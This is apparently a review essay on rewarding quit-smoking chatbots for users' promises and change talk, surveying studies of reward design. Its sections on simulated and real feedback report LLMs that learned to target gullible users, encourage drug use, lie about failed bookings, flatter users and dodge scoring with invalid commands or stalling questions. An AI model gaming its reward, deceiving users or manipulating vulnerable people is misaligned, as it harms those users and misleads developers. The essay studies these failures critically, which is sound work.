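Here k measures how strongly training favors higher-reward replies. If every demand earns a reward of 0.6 and every other reply earns 0.3, training multiplies the odds of a demand by e^(0.3k). Demands would rise from 20% of replies to 53% when k is 5 and 83% when k is 10.

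Shapira and colleagues study how training affects a model's agreement with users' false beliefs. In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and this bias predicted whether training would make a model agree more. They also show that optimization amplifies such a trait but doesn't create it, so if a chatbot almost never demands promises, training has little to amplify at first. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing. Applying a similar penalty to demands for promises would require a program that recognizes a demand however the chatbot words it.

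### Rewards that the model can influence

A chatbot may also change what its user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

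In their mathematical model, each person has a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how they judge what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action at each step can change θ as well as the outside world. The same event can then have two values, R_θ before the change and R_θ′ after it, and a developer has to choose which to add up. Two possible totals are

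real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(what happens at step t)

initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(what happens at step t)

where θₜ is the person's state at step t and θ₀ is their state at the start.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure earns −100, but it changes him so that he values each later exposure at +100. After three steps the total is +100, and under the real-time reward the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to keep exposing him. Using the initial reward would prevent this change if Bob started with ordinary views, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one.

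Scoring a promise resembles the real-time reward, because the smoker makes it after the chatbot has influenced them. Scoring by the smoker's initial wishes would have the opposite problem, because someone who arrives wanting to feel better about smoking would get a chatbot that helps with that. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing often scores best. Looking only one message ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a short horizon removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

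MI makes the choice especially difficult because its purpose is to influence what people want to do. The mathematics can't always separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence on Bob can look welcome if the same numbers describe a different situation. If "exposure" meant talking with a patient counselor and "influenced" meant wanting to quit smoking, few people would object.

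### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested these incentives in chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model with KTO, the method that needs only a good or bad label for each reply, and used the updated model for the next batch. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

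The conversations started from about 128,000 invented situations of four kinds. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. In the advice setting, users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterward. In the third setting, users tried to book travel through a tool that always failed, and in the fourth, they asked political questions.

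The model behaved well at first in almost all of these settings, but its behavior changed within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, left out the risks when giving advice, and told travelers that failed bookings had gone through. In the political setting, it agreed with extreme opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, changed in similar ways.

Assuming that every therapy user rewards bad advice is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues also made most users reward good advice. Only a minority, whom they called gameable, approved of harmful replies. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Background details described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted them when the researchers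 removed those descriptions.

Averages are a poor way to detect this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 smokers will promise anything if pressed, and training raises the share of them who promise from 20% to 90%. That adds 14 promises but raises the overall rate by only 1.4 percentage points. In the experiment, training with 2% gameable users did not change the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

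Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, first mixing conventional safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior fell only a little. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The other remedy used a second language model to reject harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then began talking users out of traveling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot learned to write clearly harmful replies even though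 it had trained only on borderline ones that the filter accepted.

All these experiments used simulated ratings as the reward. Williams and colleagues did not score commitment language. They also had no real users, partly because such experiments on people would raise ethical problems, and they acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. Their results show that a model trained this way can learn to identify a small group of persuadable people and treat them differently, provided such people exist and their messages contain something that distinguishes them.

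A reward for promises to quit would at least favor a healthy goal, but that goal could make bad replies harder to filter. A judge looking for harm would probably reject a reply that encourages drug use, and would have little reason to reject "Promise me you'll throw the pack out tonight?"

### Simulated clients who agree too easily

Developers of MI systems also use simulated clients, which avoids the ethical problem. But if those clients yield more easily than people do, a chatbot will learn that weak or pushy techniques work.

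In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), student and professional counselors practiced with a simulated patient called SimPatient. They found it realistic in many ways, but the patients mostly seemed motivated and ready to change, and the counselors wanted more resistance and ambivalence. The paper links this to how the underlying language models were trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to make a model agreeable, which makes the patients it simulates agreeable too.

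The choice of cases can add to the bias. In *CAMI*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) tested an AI counselor designed to draw out change talk. Each session ended when the simulated client became motivated, when either side closed the conversation, or after 50 turns. The simulated clients were based on 38 people from AnnoMI, the collection of recorded MI conversations, and all 38 had been chosen because a human counselor had motivated them. This excluded people whom a skilled counselor had failed to persuade, and a chatbot that helps people quit would meet many of them.

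*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) makes the same general criticism of earlier work. A counselor's success with hypothetical clients doesn't show how it would do with real ones, who can be reticent or uncooperative. Nguyen and colleagues object that earlier simulators rely on cooperative characters who respond predictably. The client in their system, CALM-IT, can resist or change the subject, and its mood and readiness to change vary from turn to turn. This client still accepted 64.3% of the counselor's attempts to redirect the conversation, the highest rate among the four systems they compared. They interpret this as a sign of good timing, but a client that gave in too easily would also produce a high rate.

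A better simulator can make a test more demanding. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* found that its own simulator, Evoke-Sim, distinguished good counselors from weak ones more clearly than simulated clients built only from a written profile. But Evoke-Sim covers only the part of MI that draws out motivation, and the researchers say further studies are needed to establish whether success with it predicts success with people.

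A simulated client that agrees too easily is a bigger problem in training than in testing. When counselors are being compared, such a client will raise all their scores, and the best counselor may still rank first. But a model trained against that client can learn exactly which replies get it to agree. This may have happened in Galland and colleagues' experiment, where a dialogue manager earned high rewards by offering its simulated clients a solution at every turn.

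### Training on real users' reactions

Meta trained a chatbot on real users' approval and tested it on the public. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured approval by the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to a message from Meta AI. Only about one message in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used it, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train Llama3-70B. For each prompt, the model generated four replies and was trained on the best one.

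Before training on the predicted score, the researchers compared it with real reactions to ten versions of the chatbot. Its correlation with the actual rate of Love reactions was 0.95, a level that very few measures of client talk reach with any outcome.

They then randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots, which differed only in how much weight training had given to Love reactions.

| | No weight | Moderate weight (0.1) | High weight (0.3) |
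|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no weight | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training led real users to click the heart 28% more often, or about 1,280 times per million messages instead of 1,000. But the chatbots had also learned to get hearts by saying goodbye. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user greeted a version trained for hearts, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

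Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This would be a serious loss in a counseling chatbot, since questions are one of the main ways MI counselors encourage people to talk. The near-perfect correlation meant that the score could rank chatbots by the hearts they would receive, but it couldn't be used to predict which habits a chatbot would pick up when trained to get more hearts.

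Han and colleagues did not measure whether the conversations benefited anyone. They chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Returning to a chatbot is a behavior, but people may do it because they enjoy the chatbot, whether or not it benefits them.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

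OpenAI attributed part of the problem to a reward that the update had added, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings can favor agreeable replies, so the new reward had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

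This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, not backed by a published experiment that removed only the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than Meta's trial of the effects of training on user feedback, but it shows how such a problem can get past a company's checks.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. That response included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal that training had just used as a reward. A developer who trained a chatbot on promises and then tested it by counting promises would likewise miss any flaws in using promises as the measure.

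### Training an MI counselor not to confront

In MI, when a client argues against changing, the counselor should neither give in nor argue back. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested what happens when training penalizes only one of those mistakes. They scored replies on goal persistence, which means keeping the conversation on the change the client came to consider, and attunement, which means respecting the client's freedom to choose and responding to what they said. A counselor who gives in is attuned but loses the goal, and one who confronts the client does the reverse.

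They took 452 moments from AnnoMI at which a client had just argued against change, and set aside 142 of them, on separate topics, for testing. For the rest, they paired a preferred reply that was good on both qualities with a rejected reply that failed in a chosen way. They then used DPO to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these pairs.

A separate language model then compared each trained model's replies with those of the original, without being told which was which. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, so 0.50 means the two did equally well.

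| Model and change | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained against confrontation | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against confrontation | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained against giving in | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained against both mistakes | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to imitate good replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
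| Qwen3-8B, given an instruction but no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training against confrontation reduced goal persistence in all three training runs of each of the three models. It clearly improved attunement in two of the models. The third, Qwen2.5, became no more attuned, even though it had confronted clients most often before training, in 60% of its replies.

In one example, a client said they drank five or six beers over an evening, but not in quick succession. The original Qwen3 pointed out that this "can still be binge drinking" and asked how the client felt about that. After training, the model agreed with the client, who was playing down the problem. It called the client's remark a good point and replied that the way they drank mattered, not the amount.

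Across all of Qwen3's test replies, the share containing directive phrases such as "you should" fell from 31% to 22%. Some of those phrases had been pushy, but others had kept the conversation on the subject. Goal persistence also dropped more when the researchers let the model move further from its starting point. With the weakest restraint they tried, the goal-persistence score fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73.

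Penalizing the opposite mistake, giving in, had little effect because the models made it in only 3% to 9% of their own replies to begin with.

The most practical result came from telling Qwen3 to "roll with the client's resistance", respect the client's autonomy and keep the session's direction open. This improved attunement far more than training did, with no significant loss of goal persistence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trained model's loss of persistence comes from optimizing against confrontation, and that a counselor can become more attuned without that loss. The second conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The prompted model's score of 0.45 comes from a single set of 142 comparisons, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.37 to 0.53, which includes the trained model's 0.40.

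The imitation result also doesn't fit their explanation well. Training Qwen3 only on good replies, with no examples of confrontation to avoid, reduced goal persistence to 0.35. Part of the drop may therefore come from the gentler style of the good replies, or from training on a small set of examples.

Measurement is another limitation. Three people with counseling training, using the same definitions, barely agreed about goal persistence (an average weighted kappa of 0.13), though they agreed more on attunement (0.42). When they compared pairs of replies, the majority agreed with the automatic judge in 76% of the decided cases for goal persistence and 71% for attunement. The study also scored only one reply at a time, and a counselor who lets a point go may return to it later.

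Chen and colleagues rewarded the counselor's conduct and never scored what the client said next. But a reward that subtracts points for sustain talk could push a chatbot in a similar direction. Mentioning binge drinking invites the client to defend their drinking, so the chatbot could avoid the penalty by agreeing with the client instead of raising the subject.

### Training that helped without visible harm

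Other developers have improved models by training them on users' reactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues raised most benchmark scores by training on real follow-up messages from logged conversations, and found little sign of damage to other abilities. But they did not test for sycophancy or look at what users did afterward.

The coding company Cursor has gone further by making users' reactions part of how it continuously trains a live product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a comparison run with real users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code. The second figure matters more here because it reflects what programmers did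 with the model's work.

Composer also learned to avoid being scored. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A quit-smoking chatbot that drives away reluctant smokers would similarly keep likely failures out of the data. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits.

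The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained with simulated users who didn't always give all the necessary information at the start. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers reduced the problem with penalties too, in this case for questions and other padding, and for replies that asked for clarification instead of answering. Meta's chatbots had asked too few questions after training and this model asked too many, so the side effect depends on what the reward favors.

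Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to keep cheating, because people trying to get something done notice when it fails them. This is a good argument for code, since a programmer usually reacts within an hour of seeing an edit and can run the program to check whether it works. It is weaker for behavior change, because a smoker who breaks a promise a few days later has no reason to tell the chatbot.

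## Designs that tie the words to later behavior

To deal with unreported broken promises, developers can correct the score so that it depends less on the chatbot's own wording, or find out what smokers did and train on that. Researchers have tried parts of both approaches, mostly outside counseling chatbots.

### Subtracting the talk a prompt draws out

A counselor's prompt explains much of what the client says next. One correction therefore gives credit only for talk beyond the usual amount:

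adjusted score = s(o) − average of s(o) after that kind of prompt

In the smoking study by Dobber and colleagues, change talk followed 66% of questions directed toward quitting and 8% of neutral questions. Suppose one chatbot asks 20 questions directed toward quitting and gets change talk after 14 of them, while another asks 20 neutral questions and gets change talk after four. The first chatbot scores higher on a simple count. But at the study's rates, its questions would be expected to draw 13.2 such answers, and the second chatbot's only 1.6. Subtracting these expected counts gives the first chatbot an adjusted score of 0.8 and the second a higher score of 2.4.

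Subtracting the average score for each category of prompt removes the reward for switching from neutral questions to leading ones. But "What worries you about the cough?" and "Promise me you'll throw the pack out tonight?" both fall into the category of questions toward quitting, so a chatbot could still gain by moving from the first to the second. Narrower categories would help, but if every possible reply had its own category, the average adjusted score would be zero for all of them and the chatbot would have nothing to learn from. The subtraction also removes credit from any kind of prompt that does help people quit.

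The averages also partly reflect when coaches choose to ask. Developers could correct for this by calculating separate averages for each kind of statement the smoker had just made, and by choosing some prompts at random.

A simpler version has been part of a real program for smokers. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, tested a virtual coach that assigned small tasks to prepare people for quitting, such as ranking their reasons. At the next session, users rated their effort (e) from 0 to 10, and the coach compared it with the average effort (ē):

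r = e/ē − 1 if e is below average, and r = (e − ē)/(10 − ē) if e is above average

If the average is 6, an effort rating of 3 gives a reward of −0.5 and a rating of 8 gives +0.5. Because the coach used a single average for all its messages, types of message that drew higher ratings still received higher rewards.

### Leaving out assent and echoes

Amrhein and colleagues didn't count bare agreement, but some newer programs do. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* instructs its classifier to count agreement with change talk the therapist has offered. A developer who used this classifier for training would need to reverse that rule, or "yeah" would get the same reward as a promise in the smoker's own words.

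Echoes of the chatbot's own words are harder to exclude. A program could compare each statement with the chatbot's previous message and discount the words they share. "I'll throw the pack out tonight" would then get little credit after "Could you throw the pack out tonight?" but full credit after "What happens now?" But people often reuse each other's words, so the rule would also discount sincere promises. The chatbot could also learn to hint at the answer without using the same words.

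A classifier can avoid some mistakes by giving no verdict. Kongsilp let the classifier of shoppers' reactions output "unclear," and the shopping assistant learned nothing from those reactions. The second of three versions gave a verdict on only 30% of the reactions in a test set. It accepted 2.9% of the reactions that a larger model had labeled negative. When Kongsilp trained the classifier without examples of booking and ordering and then tested it on such examples, it accepted 8.1% of the negative reactions. If developers built a filter for empty promises from conversations about alcohol, it might likewise let more of them through in conversations about smoking.

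### Penalizing sustain talk

Sustain talk predicts worse outcomes more consistently than change talk predicts better ones, so a designer might want to subtract points for it. A scoring guide in *MIThinker* already rates counselors on how they respond to a client's arguments for the status quo. Counselors get the top score if they consistently try to weaken those arguments, and the second-lowest if they usually choose to explore them.

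Suppose a smoker wants to quit but dreads the working day without cigarettes. The chatbot could ask, "What would be the hardest part?" The smoker answers, "The ten o'clock break. I'd miss the cigarette, and I'd miss the company. I suppose I could take a walk with Sam." Galland and colleagues' rule adds 5 points for each statement in favor of change and subtracts 5 for each statement against it, so this answer, with two reasons to keep smoking and one idea for change, would score −5. If the chatbot had said, "Let's stay with why you want to quit," the smoker might have answered, "It'd be good for my lungs," which scores 5.

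Training would favor the second reply, although it leaves the smoker with the same dread and no plan for the break. After enough such training, smokers with serious doubts would sound much like smokers with none. Sustain talk would then lose the predictive value that had justified penalizing it.

The penalty would also work against ordinary counseling. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues, 2026) describes TAMI, a quit-smoking chatbot with 12 themed sessions. Three of them invite sustain talk, because the first covers the pros and cons of smoking, the sixth its risks and rewards, and the eighth the obstacles to quitting.

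Developers can use sustain talk more safely by measuring it in a smoker's opening messages, before the chatbot has had much influence, and treating it as a baseline. The chatbot then can't improve its score by suppressing doubts the smoker has already expressed.

### Learning what the words are worth

Instead of deciding that a promise deserves 5 points, a developer could estimate its value from verified outcomes. The developer would follow a group of users until breath tests showed who had quit, then calculate

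μ(S, X) = average of B among users with talk S and characteristics X

where B is 1 for a user who quit and 0 for one who didn't. S can include several measures, such as the strength of commitments and the amount of sustain talk. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed this approach for economic studies with long delays. In a job-training experiment in California, they found that employment in the first six quarters could stand in for nine years of results. The estimates also had standard errors 35% smaller.

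*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, people who receive the new treatment must be comparable to those who don't, which random assignment ensures. Second, once researchers know S and X, knowing who was treated must not help them predict the outcome. This is Prentice's criterion with personal characteristics added. Third, the relationship between talk and outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. Training a chatbot to elicit more of the talk can easily break the third assumption, as these invented figures illustrate.

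| What the smoker says | Quit rate in the old data | Share of smokers, old chatbot | Share of smokers, new chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises without being asked | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Promises when asked | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| Makes no promise | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Predicted quit rate for all smokers | | 15% | 16.5% |

The index predicts a gain of 1.5 percentage points. But if the extra promises come from smokers who would otherwise have promised nothing, and their chance of quitting stays at 10%, the true quit rate is still 15%. If the developer follows up the new chatbot's users and refits the index, the value of a promise made on request drops from 15% to 12%, and the predicted gain disappears.

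The next round of training could again change the relationship between users' words and their later behavior, so the developer has to refit the index after every policy change. A six-month follow-up therefore limits the developer to about two updates a year.

Refitting also doesn't solve the problem of prior motivation. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured factor affecting both the early measure and the later outcome makes the index overestimate long-term effects. Even an up-to-date index could therefore give promises too much credit.

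Online companies have more experience with this problem than counselors do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants generally preferred indexes learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to build one. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome. For smoking, that would be a breath test in the first week or two rather than a promise to quit.

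Participants said that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But reversals happen, especially with changes to content quality. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a group of users, mainly filters against clickbait and pages built to show ads, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A chatbot that pressed for promises might similarly produce an immediate gain and a later loss of trust.

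Developers can also use a surrogate index to choose a policy, which is closer to what training does. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target, with 18-month revenue as the true outcome. Choosing them by revenue over the first one to six months was not detectably better than existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that a policy learned from a surrogate index gave results similar to one learned from the true outcome. This is encouraging for the method, but a promise to quit is a different kind of surrogate because it is not part of the outcome, as early revenue is part of 18-month revenue.

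### Choosing replies at random

A developer can measure what extra talk achieves by assigning reply styles at random and tracking what users do afterward. Albers and colleagues did the random assignment with more than 500 people, but didn't track whether they quit. In the first two of five sessions, their coach chose at random among five options: an appeal to commitment, an appeal to authority, an appeal to what other people do, help with planning, or no persuasion. After that, an algorithm chose based on the effort that earlier users had reported. More elaborate algorithms that also considered the user's current state, likely future state and similarity to other users seemed to work better, particularly in later sessions. The experiment measured success by how much effort people said they had put into preparing to quit, so it doesn't show whether any type of persuasion helped them do so.

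The same design could estimate the effect of added talk if the outcome were verified quitting. If a style raises the average commitment score by 2 points and the quit rate by 1 percentage point, each added point of commitment corresponds to half a percentage point of quitting. That ratio measures the effect of the talk only if the style affects quitting through talk alone. If the style also involves better listening, and that itself helps people quit, the ratio would overstate the effect of the talk.

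Comparing several styles would expose this problem. Suppose asking for a promise and helping with a plan each raise the commitment score by 2 points, but only helping with a plan raises the quit rate, by 3 percentage points. No single conversion from commitment points to quit rate fits both results. The developer can still choose the planning style, because the experiment measured its effect on quitting directly.

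### Health apps that learn from behavior

The clearest working example concerns toothbrushing. Oralytics, an app from a team that includes the statistician Susan Murphy, decides twice a day whether to send a user an encouraging prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, measure the quality of each brushing with a sensor in the toothbrush:

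Q = min(B − P, 180)

Here B is the number of seconds spent brushing, and P is the number spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 scores 110. The cap of 180 keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long.

The algorithm doesn't learn from Q alone, because a prompt that helps today may annoy the user and make later prompts less effective. Its reward is

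R = Q − C

where C is a penalty that applies only when the app sends a prompt to someone who has recently had many. It starts when the user has received prompts at roughly half of recent opportunities if they brush well, and at roughly 80% for everyone else. Trella and colleagues train on R but judge the algorithm by the total of Q, so an algorithm can't look successful just by avoiding the penalty. A developer could do the same with a chatbot by using a convenient reward for training and judging the result by verified quitting.

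The first trial enrolled 79 dental patients in Los Angeles for 70 days each. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. The algorithm updated its policy every week from all participants' data. To test whether it had really learned anything, they reran the trial in simulations where prompts had no effect in a given situation. The comparison suggested that the algorithm had correctly learned two things. Prompts helped in the evening if people had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They didn't help in the morning if people were already brushing almost ideally, had received several prompts and had opened the app the day before. An apparent benefit in a third situation was probably chance.

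Even sensor data can't show that a prompt caused the behavior that followed. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 half-day periods from the trial in which the app sent a prompt and the person brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. Researchers can still estimate the prompts' average benefit because the app chose at random whether to send each one, with probabilities that the algorithm adjusted, but prompts that arrive after brushing lower that average. The team is now running another randomized trial to test a version that adapts the timing of prompts.

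*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a second app, which used a sensor in the cap of a pill bottle. The trial randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to daily text messages or no messages for six months. An algorithm chose the content, such as whether to mention loved ones or the patient's recent record, according to how regularly patients opened their bottles. Adherence averaged 74.3% with the messages and 67.7% without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.7 to 27.1. The control group received no texts, so the trial doesn't show that messages chosen by the algorithm work better than ordinary ones.

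Other apps use rewards less directly tied to the behavior they target. MiWaves aims to reduce cannabis use among young adults, but its algorithm learns from engagement with the app and its suggested strategies, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024).

| System | What the algorithm chooses | What it learns from | How the system measures it |
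|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Whether to send a prompt | Brushing quality, minus a penalty for too many prompts | Toothbrush sensor |
| Diabetes text messages (Lauffenburger and colleagues) | Content of the daily message | Taking medication | Electronic bottle cap |
| MiWaves | Whether to send a prompt | Engagement with the app and its strategies | App use and users' own reports |
| Virtual coach (Albers and colleagues) | Type of persuasion | Effort on preparatory tasks | Users' own reports |

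Brushing suits this kind of learning because it happens twice a day and the brush records it automatically. Quitting smoking takes months to confirm, and a breath test requires the smoker's cooperation. Daily readings from a home monitor could serve as an earlier reward, but people might skip the test after smoking. If missing tests counted as neutral, a chatbot would score better when people who relapsed skipped the test than when they took it.

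These systems also need constant supervision. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in both Oralytics and MiWaves. When the MiWaves team removed some fraudulent participants without informing the algorithm, one person received a prompting decision meant for another. The researchers recommend deciding in advance what an app should do when something breaks. Oralytics, for example, stored a backup schedule of prompts on each phone.

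### Using the words without rewarding them

A chatbot can respond to change talk without being trained on it. TAMI, a chatbot for smokers, has a classifier that identifies change talk and sustain talk (statements for and against change) with an F1 score of 0.88. The chatbot uses the result to pick from 385 prewritten reflections, which cover 77 topics and five levels of change or sustain talk. A smoker's promise can therefore affect the next reply, but it doesn't make any reply more common in later conversations. Borsari and colleagues randomly assigned 39 smokers to TAMI and 41 to usual care in a pilot trial, and plan to report on its feasibility and acceptability separately.

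A chatbot that offers help only to smokers who sound ready to quit can miss others who want it, because a classifier may misread what they say or they may be reluctant to say it. Some users who expressed no interest in quitting, and so received no quit plan, told the researchers that they would still have liked to see their options.

Developers can also monitor users' words for signs of trouble. If promises doubled after an update but early breath tests stayed the same, developers could look for replies that pressed people to promise. This works only if developers don't choose new versions by how many promises each one produces, because that would make the promises a reward again.

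Training could then use the counselor's conduct, as DACT does, or the user's later behavior. Developers can assess conduct after every reply, but they need separate evidence that it helps people quit. Verified quitting doesn't require that evidence, but the result comes months later, and there is only one for perhaps hundreds of replies. A practical design might train on conduct and use verified quitting to decide whether to keep each new version.

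### How large a trial would have to be

The most direct test would randomly assign smokers to a chatbot trained on promises or to the same chatbot without that training, then compare verified quitting after six months. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two quit rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

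Suppose 8% of smokers quit with the ordinary chatbot and 11% with the trained one. These rates are assumptions, not estimates from a study. The calculation gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0979) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,496

so the trial needs almost 3,000 smokers. The number depends heavily on the size of the benefit.

| Quit rate, ordinary chatbot | Quit rate, trained chatbot | Smokers in each group |
|---|---|---|
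| 8% | 10% | about 3,210 |
| 8% | 11% | about 1,500 |
| 8% | 12% | about 880 |
| 8% | 16% | about 255 |

The trial would need to be larger still if some people missed the breath test. If 30% of the people in each group, including 30% of those who had quit, never took the test and the researchers counted them as smokers, the measured quit rates would fall from 8% and 11% to 5.6% and 7.7%. The trial would then need about 2,200 people in each group. If one chatbot caused more people to drop out than the other, the missing tests could also bias the comparison.

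Detecting a change in talk takes far fewer people than detecting a change in behavior. If the share of smokers who promise to quit rose from 30% to 45%, a trial with 160 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The same trial would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise in quitting from 8% to 11%. A developer who ran this trial would probably find a clear increase in promises and no clear effect on quitting, and could easily mistake the second result for bad luck.

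A successful large trial would show that one version of the chatbot helped more people quit, but not that further training on promises would help again, because the next version might use a different way to get more promises from users.

### Whose goal the chatbot serves

People who download a quit-smoking app have usually decided they want to quit. A reward for change talk would push a general chatbot to steer users toward quitting even if they had made no such decision and only mentioned cigarettes while asking about stress.

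The developers of motivational interviewing (MI) hold that a counselor should decide openly whether to steer a client toward change. In 2015, Miller and Rose wrote that evoking a client's arguments for change, known as change talk, is appropriate when the counselor means to help the client change. They advised counselors who intend to stay neutral to explore the pros and cons of both options evenly. A chatbot following this advice would need to know whether to encourage change or stay neutral before it replies. A reward that adds points for change talk in every conversation would reward the chatbot for eliciting it even when it should stay neutral.

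According to *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing*, Miller and Rollnick strongly opposed using the techniques of motivational interviewing without its spirit. The article adds that clients may feel controlled if they sense that a counselor supports their freedom to choose only to make them comply. A chatbot rewarded for users' promises could develop this fault if "It's up to you" drew more promises than other phrases. Training would make the phrase more common, whether or not the chatbot then accepted a refusal.

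The same article proposes counting an informed decision not to change as a good outcome. It describes a smoker who decides not to quit in the next three months because several stressful events are coming up. The doctor asks whether any support would make quitting manageable and, if the smoker still declines, asks permission to raise the subject later.

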